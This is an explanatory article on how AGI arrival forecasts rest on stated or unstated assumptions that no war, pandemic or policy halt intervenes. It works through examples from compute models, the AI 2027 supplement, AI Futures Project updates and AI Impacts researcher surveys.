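# Conditional and unconditional AGI forecasts, and the assumption that no catastrophe intervenes

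## What it means for an AGI forecast to be conditional

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers, forecasting sites and AI companies publish dates for its arrival that range from the late 2020s to the end of the century. Differing definitions of AGI account for much of that spread, as does disagreement about the speed of progress. Some of it also comes from a little-noticed assumption behind many forecasts that no war, pandemic, depression or government order will interfere.

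In an invented example, a research group models AI progress and reports a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2032 if nothing interrupts the work. A second forecaster reports 43% by the same date, taking possible interruptions into account. She may agree with the group completely, even though her number is lower. Perhaps she sees a 20% chance of a serious interruption before the end of 2032, and thinks AGI would still have a 15% chance of arriving by then if one occurred. Using the group's 50% for the other 80% of cases, her overall forecast is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 15% = 43%.

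The group's figure is a conditional forecast, meaning a probability that something happens by a date if a stated condition holds. Hers is an unconditional forecast, which accounts for every possible interruption. The most important condition for AGI dates is the no-derailment condition, which assumes that no war, pandemic, depression or policy halt delays AI development. A policy halt is a deliberate stop or slowdown of frontier AI development, by governments or by agreement among companies.

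The law of total probability connects the two figures. If the future is divided into cases that don't overlap and that cover every possibility, the overall chance of an outcome is its chance in each case, multiplied by the chance of that case and summed over all the cases. Here A stands for "AGI by the end of 2032", N for "no interruption before then", and the vertical bar for "given that".

P(A) = P(N) × P(A | N) + P(not N) × P(A | not N)

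With the invented numbers, 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 15% = 40% + 3% = 43%.

The gap between the conditional and unconditional figures equals the chance of an interruption times the amount by which an interruption would lower the probability of AGI by 2032. Here that is 0.2 × (50% − 15%), or 7 points. Even if an interruption ruled out AGI by 2032, the gap would be only 10 points. A 20% chance of interruption can therefore make the unconditional figure at most a fifth lower than the conditional one, and the assumption of no interruption cannot by itself explain a larger difference between two forecasters.

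Both figures are cumulative probabilities, meaning the chance that an event has happened by a given date. A cumulative probability can only rise as the date moves out, and the median year is the year in which it reaches 50%. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions about the future, has a ladder of markets that makes this easy to see. In April 2025 the prices on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and its sister markets stood at 5% before 2026, 19% before 2027, 34% before 2028, 52% before 2029 and 65% before 2030. The 50% line falls late in 2028, so 2028 was the median year. Subtracting neighbouring rungs gives the chance for a single year, and 2028 had the most, at 18 points. (The prices are long out of date and matter now only for their form.)

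Most people quote the median year and drop the rest of the curve, which makes the two invented forecasts look further apart or closer together than they are. The group's median year is 2032. The second forecaster gives only a 43% chance by then, so her median comes later, by an amount that depends on how steeply her curve climbs. At 13 points a year, the pace of Manifold's ladder just past its median, the remaining 7 points take about half a year. On a flatter curve, they can take several years.

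### Where AGI dates come from

Published dates come from four kinds of source, and they put different things behind the same-looking year.

Compute-centric models predict AI capability mainly from the growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. The modeller estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI of some given ability, then projects spending, chips and algorithms forward to find when that much will be available. An older model of this type, the Direct Approach from the research institute Epoch, based its estimate of the required computation on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how AI systems improve with more training. With Epoch's default inputs, it gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI (usually defined as AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) and a 70% chance by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct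 Approach model inputs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The probability rises by less than 1.5 points a year on average between those dates, so a 7-point adjustment could move the median by about five years. According to the post, the default inputs extrapolate historical trends and do not represent the all-things-considered view of Epoch's staff, which would also account for what the model leaves out.

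A more recent example is the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with its own model. Since August 2026, it has stated its forecasts on the condition that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It is not AGI, so mid-2028 is not an AGI forecast.

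A written scenario tells one possible future as a story with dated steps. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in 2025. Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the stage at which AI research starts to speed itself up) had already moved to 2028 before publication. The team kept the story centred on 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year. The median can be later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about 80% of possible futures would be slower.

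Expert surveys collect probabilities from many people and merge them. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Each respondent gave three pairs of year and probability for a milestone. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve for "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. In a newer round of the same series, with answers from December 2024, the 50% year moved to 2042, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

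The form of the question alone can shift a survey median by many years. In the 2023 round, some respondents estimated probabilities for fixed years, and the others estimated years for fixed probabilities. The first group's 50% point for machine intelligence was 34 years away, and the second group's was 17 years away. That gap is far larger than the shift the 7-point adjustment in the hypothetical case would usually cause.

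Forecasting platforms and prediction markets update continuously. On a platform, each participant enters a probability distribution over dates, and the site combines them. In a market, traders buy and sell, and the price is treated as a probability. On 20 June 2026, the median forecast for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, the best-known platform, was 23 June 2028, with a range from November 2026 to March 2032, based on about 1,700 forecasters. A system counts as weakly general if it passes a fixed list of tests, which require much less than AGI as defined above.

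Metaculus' harder question is *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Its criteria include a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges ask difficult questions to try to tell the machine from a person. An old copy of the page shows a median of November 2031, with 2.3% of the probability after 2199. Forecasters there can put weight on "not for centuries", so the median is not conditional on such a system arriving. Manifold's question of the same name resolves by the same criteria, but in April 2026 it displayed an expected year, about 2036. An expected year is an average, and very late dates raise an average more than a median, so the two sites report different statistics for the same question.

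### Stated premises, silence, and "if it arrives at all"

Forecasts called "conditional" differ in what they leave out. In the plainest case, the forecaster states a premise. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" before asking about high-level machine intelligence. A respondent who thought a great-power war was likely in the 2030s was supposed to set that belief aside. The 2047 median is therefore conditional on that assumption, though people often quote it as an unconditional prediction.

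Silence is harder to interpret. The same team also asked when machines could do every occupation, and there they gave no instruction about disruption. The 50% year came out at 2116. Some respondents may have counted wars and halts in, others may have carried the earlier habit of ignoring them over from elsewhere in their thinking, and the published median blends the two. (Grace and colleagues mention the missing instruction as one possible reason for the gap of about 70 years. They do not claim to know what caused it.)

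It can also be unclear whether a model's forecast is conditional, if the model has no variable for interruptions and its makers never say whether they exclude them. Treating such a forecast as conditional on smooth progress is probably the better default, but it is not quite accurate, because a trend fitted to recent history already reflects whatever went wrong in those years, including the Covid-19 pandemic. The forecast therefore allows for ordinary trouble to some unknown extent, but not for events with no example in its data, such as a world war or an international ban on large training runs.

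An arrival-conditional forecast gives a date on the assumption that AGI arrives before some limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports one from a panel that answered in April and May 2026. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the forecast median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

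So the panel's cumulative probability reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the headline date of 2050. In futures without AGI before 2100, the chance of AGI by 2050 is zero, so by the law of total probability the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. By 2065 it is 0.8 × 75% = 60%, and a straight line between those two points gives the 2057 date. The estimate is rough because it multiplies medians that may come from different people.

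This condition also differs from the no-derailment condition. The panel's forecast still includes a future in which a war delays AGI from 2045 to 2060, because AGI arrives before 2100. The condition excludes only futures in which AGI does not arrive by then, whether because development halts permanently or because the problem turns out to be too hard.

### An event and a derailing event

To estimate the chance that a no-derailment condition holds, a forecaster needs to decide what would break it. An event breaks the condition only if it delays AGI past the date in question, which many wars and pandemics would not do.

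In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) distinguished the chance of a disruptive event from the chance that it derails AGI. They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it, and five of the ten concern derailment. For a severe economic depression, they assumed a chance of about 0.5% a year, or 10% over twenty years. They then supposed that half of such depressions would not delay AGI, which left a 5% chance of derailment. They put the chance of a natural pandemic on the scale of the 1918 influenza at roughly 18% over twenty years, but the chance that a natural pandemic delays AGI beyond 2043 at only 5%. The difference covers cases in which vaccines come quickly, the delay is short enough to leave time, or the pandemic strikes after AGI already exists. These figures are judgements, and they admit that hard quantitative support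 for the pandemic figure is difficult to find. Even for a reader who prefers other numbers, it is still right to estimate the chance of derailment separately from the chance of the event.

The chance of derailment also depends on when forecasters expect AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if AGI came within their twenty-year window, it would come near the end, leaving a long time in which wars or depressions could derail progress. They advise anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years to cut their derailment figures substantially.

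The invented case gives the same answer whether it uses the chance of an interrupting event or the chance of derailment, as long as the two aren't mixed. The 20% was the chance of an event, so the sum needed a second term for AGI arriving by 2032 anyway. To restate it as a chance of derailment, suppose the interrupted futures would otherwise have had the same 50% chance of AGI by 2032. An interruption cuts that to 15%, which prevents seven in ten of the arrivals that would have happened by then. The chance of derailment is then 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%, and 50% × 0.86 gives 43% again, with no second term. Multiplying 50% by 0.8 and stopping there gives 40%, because it assumes that every interruption prevents AGI by 2032. Using the 14% and also adding a second term gives about 45%, because it double-counts the arrivals that happen despite an interruption.

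The assumption in that restatement is doubtful. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect war and regulation to become more likely as AGI visibly approaches, because rival states and a frightened public would react. If they are right, the forecast should be adjusted using the chance of derailment in futures where AGI was otherwise on course, and the historical rate of wars would be too low an estimate.

### The order of work

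Before comparing two published forecasts, a reader needs to identify the condition each one assumes, which may be stated, left unsaid or built into the question, along with its definition of AGI and the statistic it reports. The next step is to estimate the probability that the condition holds over the forecast's own period, since the chance of war by 2043 is not the chance of war by 2032. The reader can then convert one forecast into the other's terms. The two-case sum above is enough for a single date, but converting a whole curve requires the length of the delay and the risk in each year.

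If the second forecaster in the invented case had said 30% instead of 43%, the conversion would still account for 7 points of the difference. The other 13 would have to come from a different definition of AGI, a higher estimate of the risk of interruption, or a different view of how fast AI is improving.

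## Finding the assumptions in compute models and scenarios

A forecast can depend on a condition that the modeller states, or on one built in by leaving something out of the calculation. Stated conditions usually appear near the headline result or in a note on method. A reader can find what was left out by going through the inputs and checking whether a war, a pandemic or a ban on large training runs would change any of them. If an event would change none of the inputs, the forecast date applies only to futures without that event, even if the modeller doesn't say so.

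### Models that price a training run

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used the human brain as a yardstick for how much computation an advanced AI would need. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a human brain and how much more each unit of computation would accomplish as algorithms improved, and reached a median of 2050 for transformative AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) briefly summarizes her "biological anchors" report.

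Strictly, 2050 is the median year in which someone could afford the training run, which may not be the year the AI is built. Suppose the run takes 10^30 operations and a dollar buys 10^19 of them, so it costs $100 billion. If operations per dollar double every year and the richest developer will spend $25 billion on one run, the run becomes affordable in two years. A depression that halves the developer's budget adds a third year, because the budget is an input to the model. A government ban on the run would leave the date unchanged, even though it could stop the run from happening.

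The AI Futures Project describes brain-anchored forecasts as estimating the computation AGI would take and then predicting that AGI "will happen when we have that much compute". The second step includes the assumption that nothing derails development. For AGI to arrive, a developer still has to decide to spend the money, build the data centre, find a training method that works, and finish the run without anyone stopping it. Cotra's date is closest to a feasibility forecast, meaning a forecast of when something would be technically possible at full speed, whether or not anyone does it. Her date could still be too late if AGI needs less computation than the brain comparison suggests.

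Tom Davidson's full takeoff model (2023) and GATE, a 2025 model from Epoch AI, use the same method to set their computing requirement and add a feedback loop. Both divide AI research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute (training computation multiplied by software efficiency) it takes to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. As AI automates more tasks, research speeds up and software improves, which raises effective compute and lets AI automate still more. Davidson's model gave AGI in 2040 with his own settings, and GATE gives 2034 with its median settings.

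A depression or a chip shortage can enter these models only if the user redraws the curves for investment or chips. The models have no curve for caution inside a company, because the share of automated tasks rises with effective compute, and the calculation counts every research task AI could do as one it does. If a company kept its AI away from its own research for safety reasons, the forecast would no longer hold, even though no input had changed.

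The AI Futures Project's summary includes no condition about interruptions for any of the three models. It is a second-hand account with only a few sentences on each, so the original reports are better sources for quoting Cotra, Davidson or Epoch on this point. The forecast dates have also moved a great deal for reasons unrelated to interruptions. When the AI Futures Project put newer figures for computing power and algorithms into Davidson's model, the median moved from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

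### The condition at the top of the AI 2027 supplement

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the numerical supplement on timing to the *AI 2027* scenario, states its condition before any results. It forecasts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The dates hold "assuming no large-scale catastrophes happen", with a solar flare, a pandemic and nuclear war as examples. They also assume "no government or self-imposed slowdown" and "no significant supply chain disruptions". The Alignment Forum copy, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, opens with the same condition.

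The simpler of the supplement's two models shows why the supplement needs such a line. The model starts from a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This measure, the time horizon, is the longest task an AI can finish reliably, counted in the time the task takes a person. In March 2025 it was 15 minutes at 80% reliability. Jurkovic's central guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 240 hours, or about a month and a half of working time. That is about ten doublings, which at 4.5 months each would end in late 2028. His median was earlier, in 2027, because the model also allows for doublings that get quicker and for AI that speeds up research. The model assumes that work continues without interruption and has no input for lost months.

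The forecast allows for money getting tighter over several years, but not for a sudden stop. Its second model starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds up the gaps between doing well on it and doing the real job. In that model, Lifland and Jurkovic halved the growth of computing power from 2029, because investors may not be able to keep raising their spending. They also slowed the growth of the research workforce from about 2028.

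The supplement then gives each forecaster's final, "all-things-considered" view. Lifland's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028, and his final view was 2030. Jurkovic's models both gave 2027, and his final view was 2028. These final views were supposed to include influences "such as geopolitics and macroeconomics", which fits poorly with the heading, which excludes war and government slowdowns.

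The page is consistent under two readings. The condition may cover the whole page, so that the final views count only milder troubles, such as a recession or trade restrictions that stop short of a serious disruption. A depression is hard to place, since the condition doesn't name one. Or the condition may cover only the models, and the final views count everything. The condition heads the whole supplement, which supports the first reading, but Lifland and Jurkovic repeat it, without the clause on supply chains, among the inputs to the second model, which supports the second reading. The forecasters don't seem to have shared one reading, since FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that contributed a later date, lists government intervention among its reasons.

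Lifland's later explanation makes the first reading more likely for his own number. In December 2025, he attributed the gap between his model and his final view to an instinct that the model had unknown faults. Faults did turn up, and in May 2025 he corrected both models, mostly to allow for diminishing returns to research, which moved their medians to February 2029 and March 2030. The team later found a programming error that had exaggerated the effect of AI on research and shifted the median by about nine months. These corrections moved the model's output most of the way to his 2030, and none of them involved war or regulation.

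### What a scenario leaves out

The story in *AI 2027* has no condition of this kind, because each event in a story either happens or doesn't. Interruptions can drop out of a story without anyone deciding to exclude them, as Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who picks the likeliest outcome month by month will always write that nothing happened. Over two years, though, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. Lifland said the team had tried to avoid this problem and probably hadn't gone far enough.

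The team did include politics in the story. Lifland said they tried to write what they thought most likely on the large questions, including government involvement. China steals the leading company's AI early in 2027, and the US government becomes more involved as it realizes what the technology can do. A committee of officials and company staff later votes on whether to slow down. In one of the two endings, the company slows down for a few months.

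That vote comes after AI has taken over coding, so the story and the supplement agree up to the superhuman coder. The AI 2027 website describes a role-playing exercise that starts at the same point, in April 2027, because the team thought major government intervention unlikely before anyone builds an automated research engineer. If they were right, assuming no slowdown matters little for a forecast of the superhuman coder. It matters much more for a forecast of superintelligence, because the assumption then has to hold through the months in which the team's own story puts a slowdown to a vote.

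### How the AI Futures Project settled what it was forecasting

In December 2025 the same group, now the AI Futures Project, replaced the supplement's models with the AI Futures Model. The new model still uses METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute is needed to automate coding. It then uses projections of computing power, research staff and experiments to forecast when a company will reach that amount, and later stages extend the forecast to superintelligence. The first milestone is the automated coder defined in section 1.

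This model, too, allows growth to slow as developers run short of chips, investment, recruits or energy. It has no variable for the chance of a war or a halt, and the December post doesn't open with a condition as the April supplement did. The omission matters little near the median but a good deal in the tail. With Lifland's settings, the model's median for the automated coder was late 2030 and its 90th percentile was 2062. At an invented rate of 1% a year, the chance of at least one derailing event would be about 5% by the median and 30% by 2062. The project itself warns that reality is more likely to diverge from the model at later dates.

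Readers of that post could not have told whether its dates were conditional. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged on 16 August 2026 that they had not been very clear about whether they were forecasting when milestones would actually appear, or when they would appear if nothing held progress back. Their supplementary materials had implied that they adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, but in practice they hadn't thought much about it, and some of them had been "explicitly assuming the opposite". From then on, their forecasts would be "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible", which they considered more informative than guessing the odds of various slowdowns.

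They also edited the supplementary materials to match, so the supplement now includes a clear condition that not all the forecasters had in mind when they made their December 2025 and April 2026 forecasts. Those forecasts, including Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median from April, are best treated as a mix of conditional and unconditional. They are probably closer to conditional, because the group's reasons for them were almost all technical. The reasons for the April revision were a new version of METR's measurements, newly tested AI systems, a faster doubling time, and a lower bar for the automated coder.

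The August post also introduced a simpler forecast, which extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift was 2, that the quantity (uplift − 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. That quantity must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. The forecast has no other inputs, so a war could enter it only as a slower doubling time.

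The fuller model now explicitly simulates the leading company's training run, which makes it more useful for studying interruptions. Users can estimate how far a policy that cuts the computing power available for AI development would delay the automated coder. The model does not estimate how likely such a cut is.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November 2026, changed the wording again. It forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This milestone comes after the automated coder, and is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new date came from METR's estimate that the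 AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI itself, and not from the change of condition.

Read literally, the November condition is narrower than the August one. A pandemic isn't deliberate and a two-week pause for safety checks isn't substantial, so neither would violate it. The November wording may only be shorthand for the August condition, which was meant to last. A careful reader would still quote each forecast with its own wording, because a war in 2027 would violate the August condition but arguably not the November one.

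A forecast's condition may also appear some distance from the number it applies to. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies to the November update that the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a little under 50%. He gives no condition in that sentence, but the next one, on the end of 2028, supposes that "we do nothing to slow down", and he later adds that collective action by companies or governments would make "these timelines" longer. Together, these passages make his 2027 figure conditional on no deliberate slowdown. He and the AI Futures Project therefore disagree about AI progress while making much the same assumption about slowdowns.

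### Adjusted forecasts that are still conditional

In the AI Futures Project's posts, an "all-things-considered" date has mostly meant one adjusted for weaknesses of the model, so it does not necessarily include the chance of war.

In December 2025, Lifland adjusted his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. His two main reasons were that the model might have undiscovered limitations and mistakes, and that a shortage of training data might slow progress more than the model allows for. He also raised his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Both reasons concern how hard the problem is or how well the model describes it, so they would apply equally in a world with no chance of war or regulation.

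In the same post, Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the spread on both sides, giving a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. He cited doubts about METR's trend, his intuition that coding was less than five years from automation, and some private information. Allowing for interruptions would have moved the forecast only toward later dates. In August 2026 he adopted the model's date for the automated coder but moved it one month earlier.

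Lifland also adjusted the later stages of the forecast, raising the chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model omits the automation of chip design and production. Neither the model nor this adjustment accounts for the possibility that a government intervenes during those three years.

Halstead's August 2026 adjustment is the easiest to mistake for an unconditional forecast. With his settings, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. His reasons for caution included "unknown unknowns" and the chance that unreliable or misaligned AI would become the bottleneck. Some other considerations, such as higher expected spending on AI, pointed towards earlier dates.

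Halstead published his 70% and 60% figures in the post that made all the group's forecasts conditional on full technical speed, so neither figure accounts for wars or halts. Someone who knew only the two numbers could easily think the lower one did, because going from 70% to 60% removes one-seventh of the probability, about what a forecaster would remove for a 14% chance of derailment. If the chance of derailment before January 2030 were 10%, his unconditional figure would be 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%.

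An adjusted forecast accounts for interruptions only if the forecaster lists them among the reasons for the adjustment. An adjustment in the expected direction, or of the expected size, is not evidence that interruptions were among those reasons.

### Why full technical speed is a stronger condition than no catastrophe

Even without a catastrophe, AI could develop more slowly than is technically feasible. A government might require three months of safety tests before each large training run, a company might keep a new system out of its own research until it trusts the system, or two companies might agree to delay a project. A forecast that assumes only "no catastrophe" has to allow for such delays, while a forecast conditional on going "as fast as is technically feasible" excludes them, along with wars and pandemics.

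The April 2025 supplement falls between the two. It excludes a "government or self-imposed slowdown" as well as catastrophes, but doesn't specify whether a few weeks of paperwork counts as a slowdown. Under the August 2026 wording, a few weeks would count.

However, caution delays these milestones only when it concerns training the system or using it for further research. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast what a company has internally, and they subtracted about a month from their dates because public releases come later. A company that finishes a system but withholds it from customers has therefore still reached the milestone.

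The stronger condition is also less likely to hold. Section 1's invented forecaster gave a 20% chance of a serious interruption before the end of 2032, a 50% chance of AGI by then without one, and a 15% chance with one, for an overall 43%. Suppose that her 50% had assumed full technical speed, and that she gives this only a 10% chance of happening. In the other 70% of cases nothing dramatic occurs, but ordinary rules and caution lower the chance of AGI by 2032 to 45%. The sum is then

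0.1 × 50% + 0.7 × 45% + 0.2 × 15% = 39.5%.

Ordinary friction lowers the forecast by 3.5 points here, and the interruptions lower it by 7. A reader who converts an AI Futures Project forecast into an unconditional one by adjusting only for the odds of war and a policy halt will get a probability that is too high, because it leaves out the effect of friction.

The condition is also hard to apply cleanly. A trend fitted to past years includes the effects of those years' safety tests, delays and other troubles, so the forecast is slightly slower than "as fast as is technically feasible" suggests. The AI Futures Project's inputs also reflect limits on investment and recruitment, so "feasible" in practice means feasible with the money and people that companies are likely to have. The condition therefore excludes only new regulation and new voluntary restraint.

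| Model | Date | Output | Stated condition | Interruptions left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 2020 | Year a transformative training run becomes affordable; median 2050 | None in the AI Futures Project's summary | Wars, pandemics and depressions, unless the user changes the spending or price curves; any ban on an affordable run |
| Davidson's full takeoff model | 2023 | AGI in 2040 with his settings; late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data | None in the AI Futures Project's summary | The same, plus company caution about using AI for research |
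| Epoch AI's GATE | 2025 | AGI in 2034 with median settings | None in the AI Futures Project's summary | The same as for Davidson's model |
| *AI 2027* supplement | April 2025 | Superhuman coder; Lifland's model medians 2027 and 2028, final view 2030 | No large-scale catastrophe, government or self-imposed slowdown, or significant supply chain disruption | Everything the condition names; unclear for depressions and for the final views |
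| *AI 2027* scenario | April 2025 | One path, with coding automated in 2027 and superintelligence about a year later | None; a story is a single path | Any war or halt before AI automates coding |
| AI Futures Model | December 2025 | Automated coder; Lifland's model median late 2030, final view mid-2032 | Supplementary materials implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns | Unclear, since the forecasters made different assumptions |
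| AI Futures Model, revised | August 2026 | Automated coder; Halstead's model 70% by January 2030, final view 60% | Progress "as fast as is technically feasible" | All non-technical delays, including new regulation and voluntary caution |
| AI Futures Project's November update | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 | "No substantial deliberate slowdown" | Policy halts and large voluntary pauses; read literally, not wars or pandemics |

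## Finding the assumptions in expert surveys and forecasting platforms

The largest series of surveys of AI researchers produces conditional forecasts, because its organisers ask respondents to set disruptions aside. Questions on forecasting platforms are unconditional as written, but the way platforms reward forecasters gives them a reason to answer a slightly different question. Readers usually take both surveys and platforms to be unconditional because a person, unlike a model built with no way to include wars, can consider any event.

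### The premise in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace and colleagues wrote up the 2023 round. The questionnaire for the 2022 round, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), shows what respondents saw when they gave their dates.

Respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, defined as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The definition excluded tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and ended with "Think feasibility, not adoption." Respondents were also instructed, in a separate line directly above the answer boxes, to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This line appeared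 in both versions of the question. Some respondents gave the number of years until the probability of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

The instruction about disruption excludes futures in which a war or a collapse stops research. The instruction about feasibility excludes the time between when a machine can do a job and when anyone uses it for that job, so a law against AI doctors would not make the date later.

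Neither line makes clear whether forecasts should account for a policy halt. A treaty banning large training runs would leave most of human science untouched, and a respondent who favours such a treaty wouldn't call it "negative", so she might include that possibility in her forecast. A colleague who thinks the treaty would be a disaster for his field might exclude it, and both would be following the instructions.

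AI Impacts put its question about jobs to a different set of respondents. They first estimated when machines could take over four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and finally estimated the date of "full automation of labor", when machines could take over every occupation. The definition has the same line on feasibility and the same exception for juries, but no line about disruption.

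The answers about jobs are still partly conditional. Under the questionnaire's definition, full automation arrives once "machines could be built" to do any job. It would therefore arrive even if a government forbade engineers to build machines they knew how to build, but a war that stopped the research beforehand would delay it.

Later questions in the 2022 questionnaire rest on a different assumption. Before asking how good or bad the effects of HLMI would be, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that it "will at some point exist", so their answers are not evidence about when it will arrive. The survey produced HLMI dates that assume undisrupted science, job dates with no stated assumption, and views on impact that assume HLMI arrives, so anyone quoting a figure from it needs to know which question it answers.

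The results of the four rounds are as follows. Each year is the point at which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Round | HLMI (premise of no major disruption) | Full automation of labour (no such premise) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | More than 60 years after HLMI | Over 60 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024, published September 2026 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

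AI Impacts first published the 2022 HLMI figure as 2059, then revised it to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning. Some sources, such as Portfolio, still give 2059.

The no-catastrophe premise very probably applies to all four HLMI dates. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' methods *FAQ* that the team has used almost entirely identical questions every year. That makes the series more useful than any single date in it. In 2016 the 50% point was 45 years away, and in 2024 it was 18 years away. A constant premise can't have caused that change, so either researchers' expectations of the technology changed or the mix of respondents did, since the survey went from two publication venues to six in 2023.

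### How the premise gets lost

The abstract of the paper by Grace and colleagues gives its 2047 forecast in a sentence that begins "If science continues undisrupted". People who cite the forecast tend to leave out this condition.

Portfolio's article about the newest round gives the 2042 date and explains what HLMI means. Its note on method includes the response rate (10%), the number of respondents in the analysis (1,580), the age of the data (over 18 months at publication), and a warning that staff of leading AI companies are probably under-represented. The note doesn't mention disruption, so a reader would take 2042 as the researchers' unconditional forecast.

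Specialists also leave out the condition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 2047 and 2060 medians without it, shortly before warning that the framing of a survey question can substantially change the result.

Those are two examples, and nobody seems to have counted how often press reports leave the premise out. The closest count is in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), which covers the first 20 scholarly articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Seven of them gave a date for HLMI or for full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Adamczewski was checking which milestone the articles cited, not whether they quoted the instructions. But the premise is attached to HLMI, so his count shows that the articles mostly cite the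 conditional date and rarely cite the date from the question without a premise, which is 69 years later.

Adamczewski wanted a single headline figure that would make this kind of selection harder. He pooled the answers to both questions with equal weight and took the median of the individual forecasts, where Grace and colleagues had taken the mean. The pooled forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. Pooling is a sensible way to handle two wordings of one question, but it makes the problem of conditions worse. Half the weight comes from people who were told to assume undisrupted science and half from people who were not, so 2073 is neither a conditional nor an unconditional date. He mentions the difference in a footnote, but the short summaries he recommends for public use include no condition. The HLMI date, stated with its premise, is safer for comparing forecasts.

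### Whether respondents follow it

Respondents may read the instruction and then forget it, in which case their HLMI dates would not reflect the condition. The instruction is hard to miss, since it appears immediately above the answer boxes. AI Impacts also tested the questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant. It would probably have noticed if people misunderstood the instruction, but it is less likely to have noticed if they understood it and then gave it no weight while thinking about chips and algorithms.

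The answers themselves allow a rough test, because only the HLMI question has the premise. Suppose respondents obey it, and suppose they also think serious disruptions are likely. The HLMI probabilities should then be higher than those for full automation, by the amount that disruption would subtract. They are indeed much higher. Adamczewski tabulated the raw answers from 2023, including those of the respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates:

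| Horizon | HLMI, mean probability | Full automation of labour, mean probability | Share of the HLMI probability missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (2033) | 18.3% | 6.0% | 67% |
| 20 years (2043) | 34.7% | 12.3% | 65% |

(The respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities are no use here. A few of them wrote enormous numbers, and the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation is about 784,000 years.)

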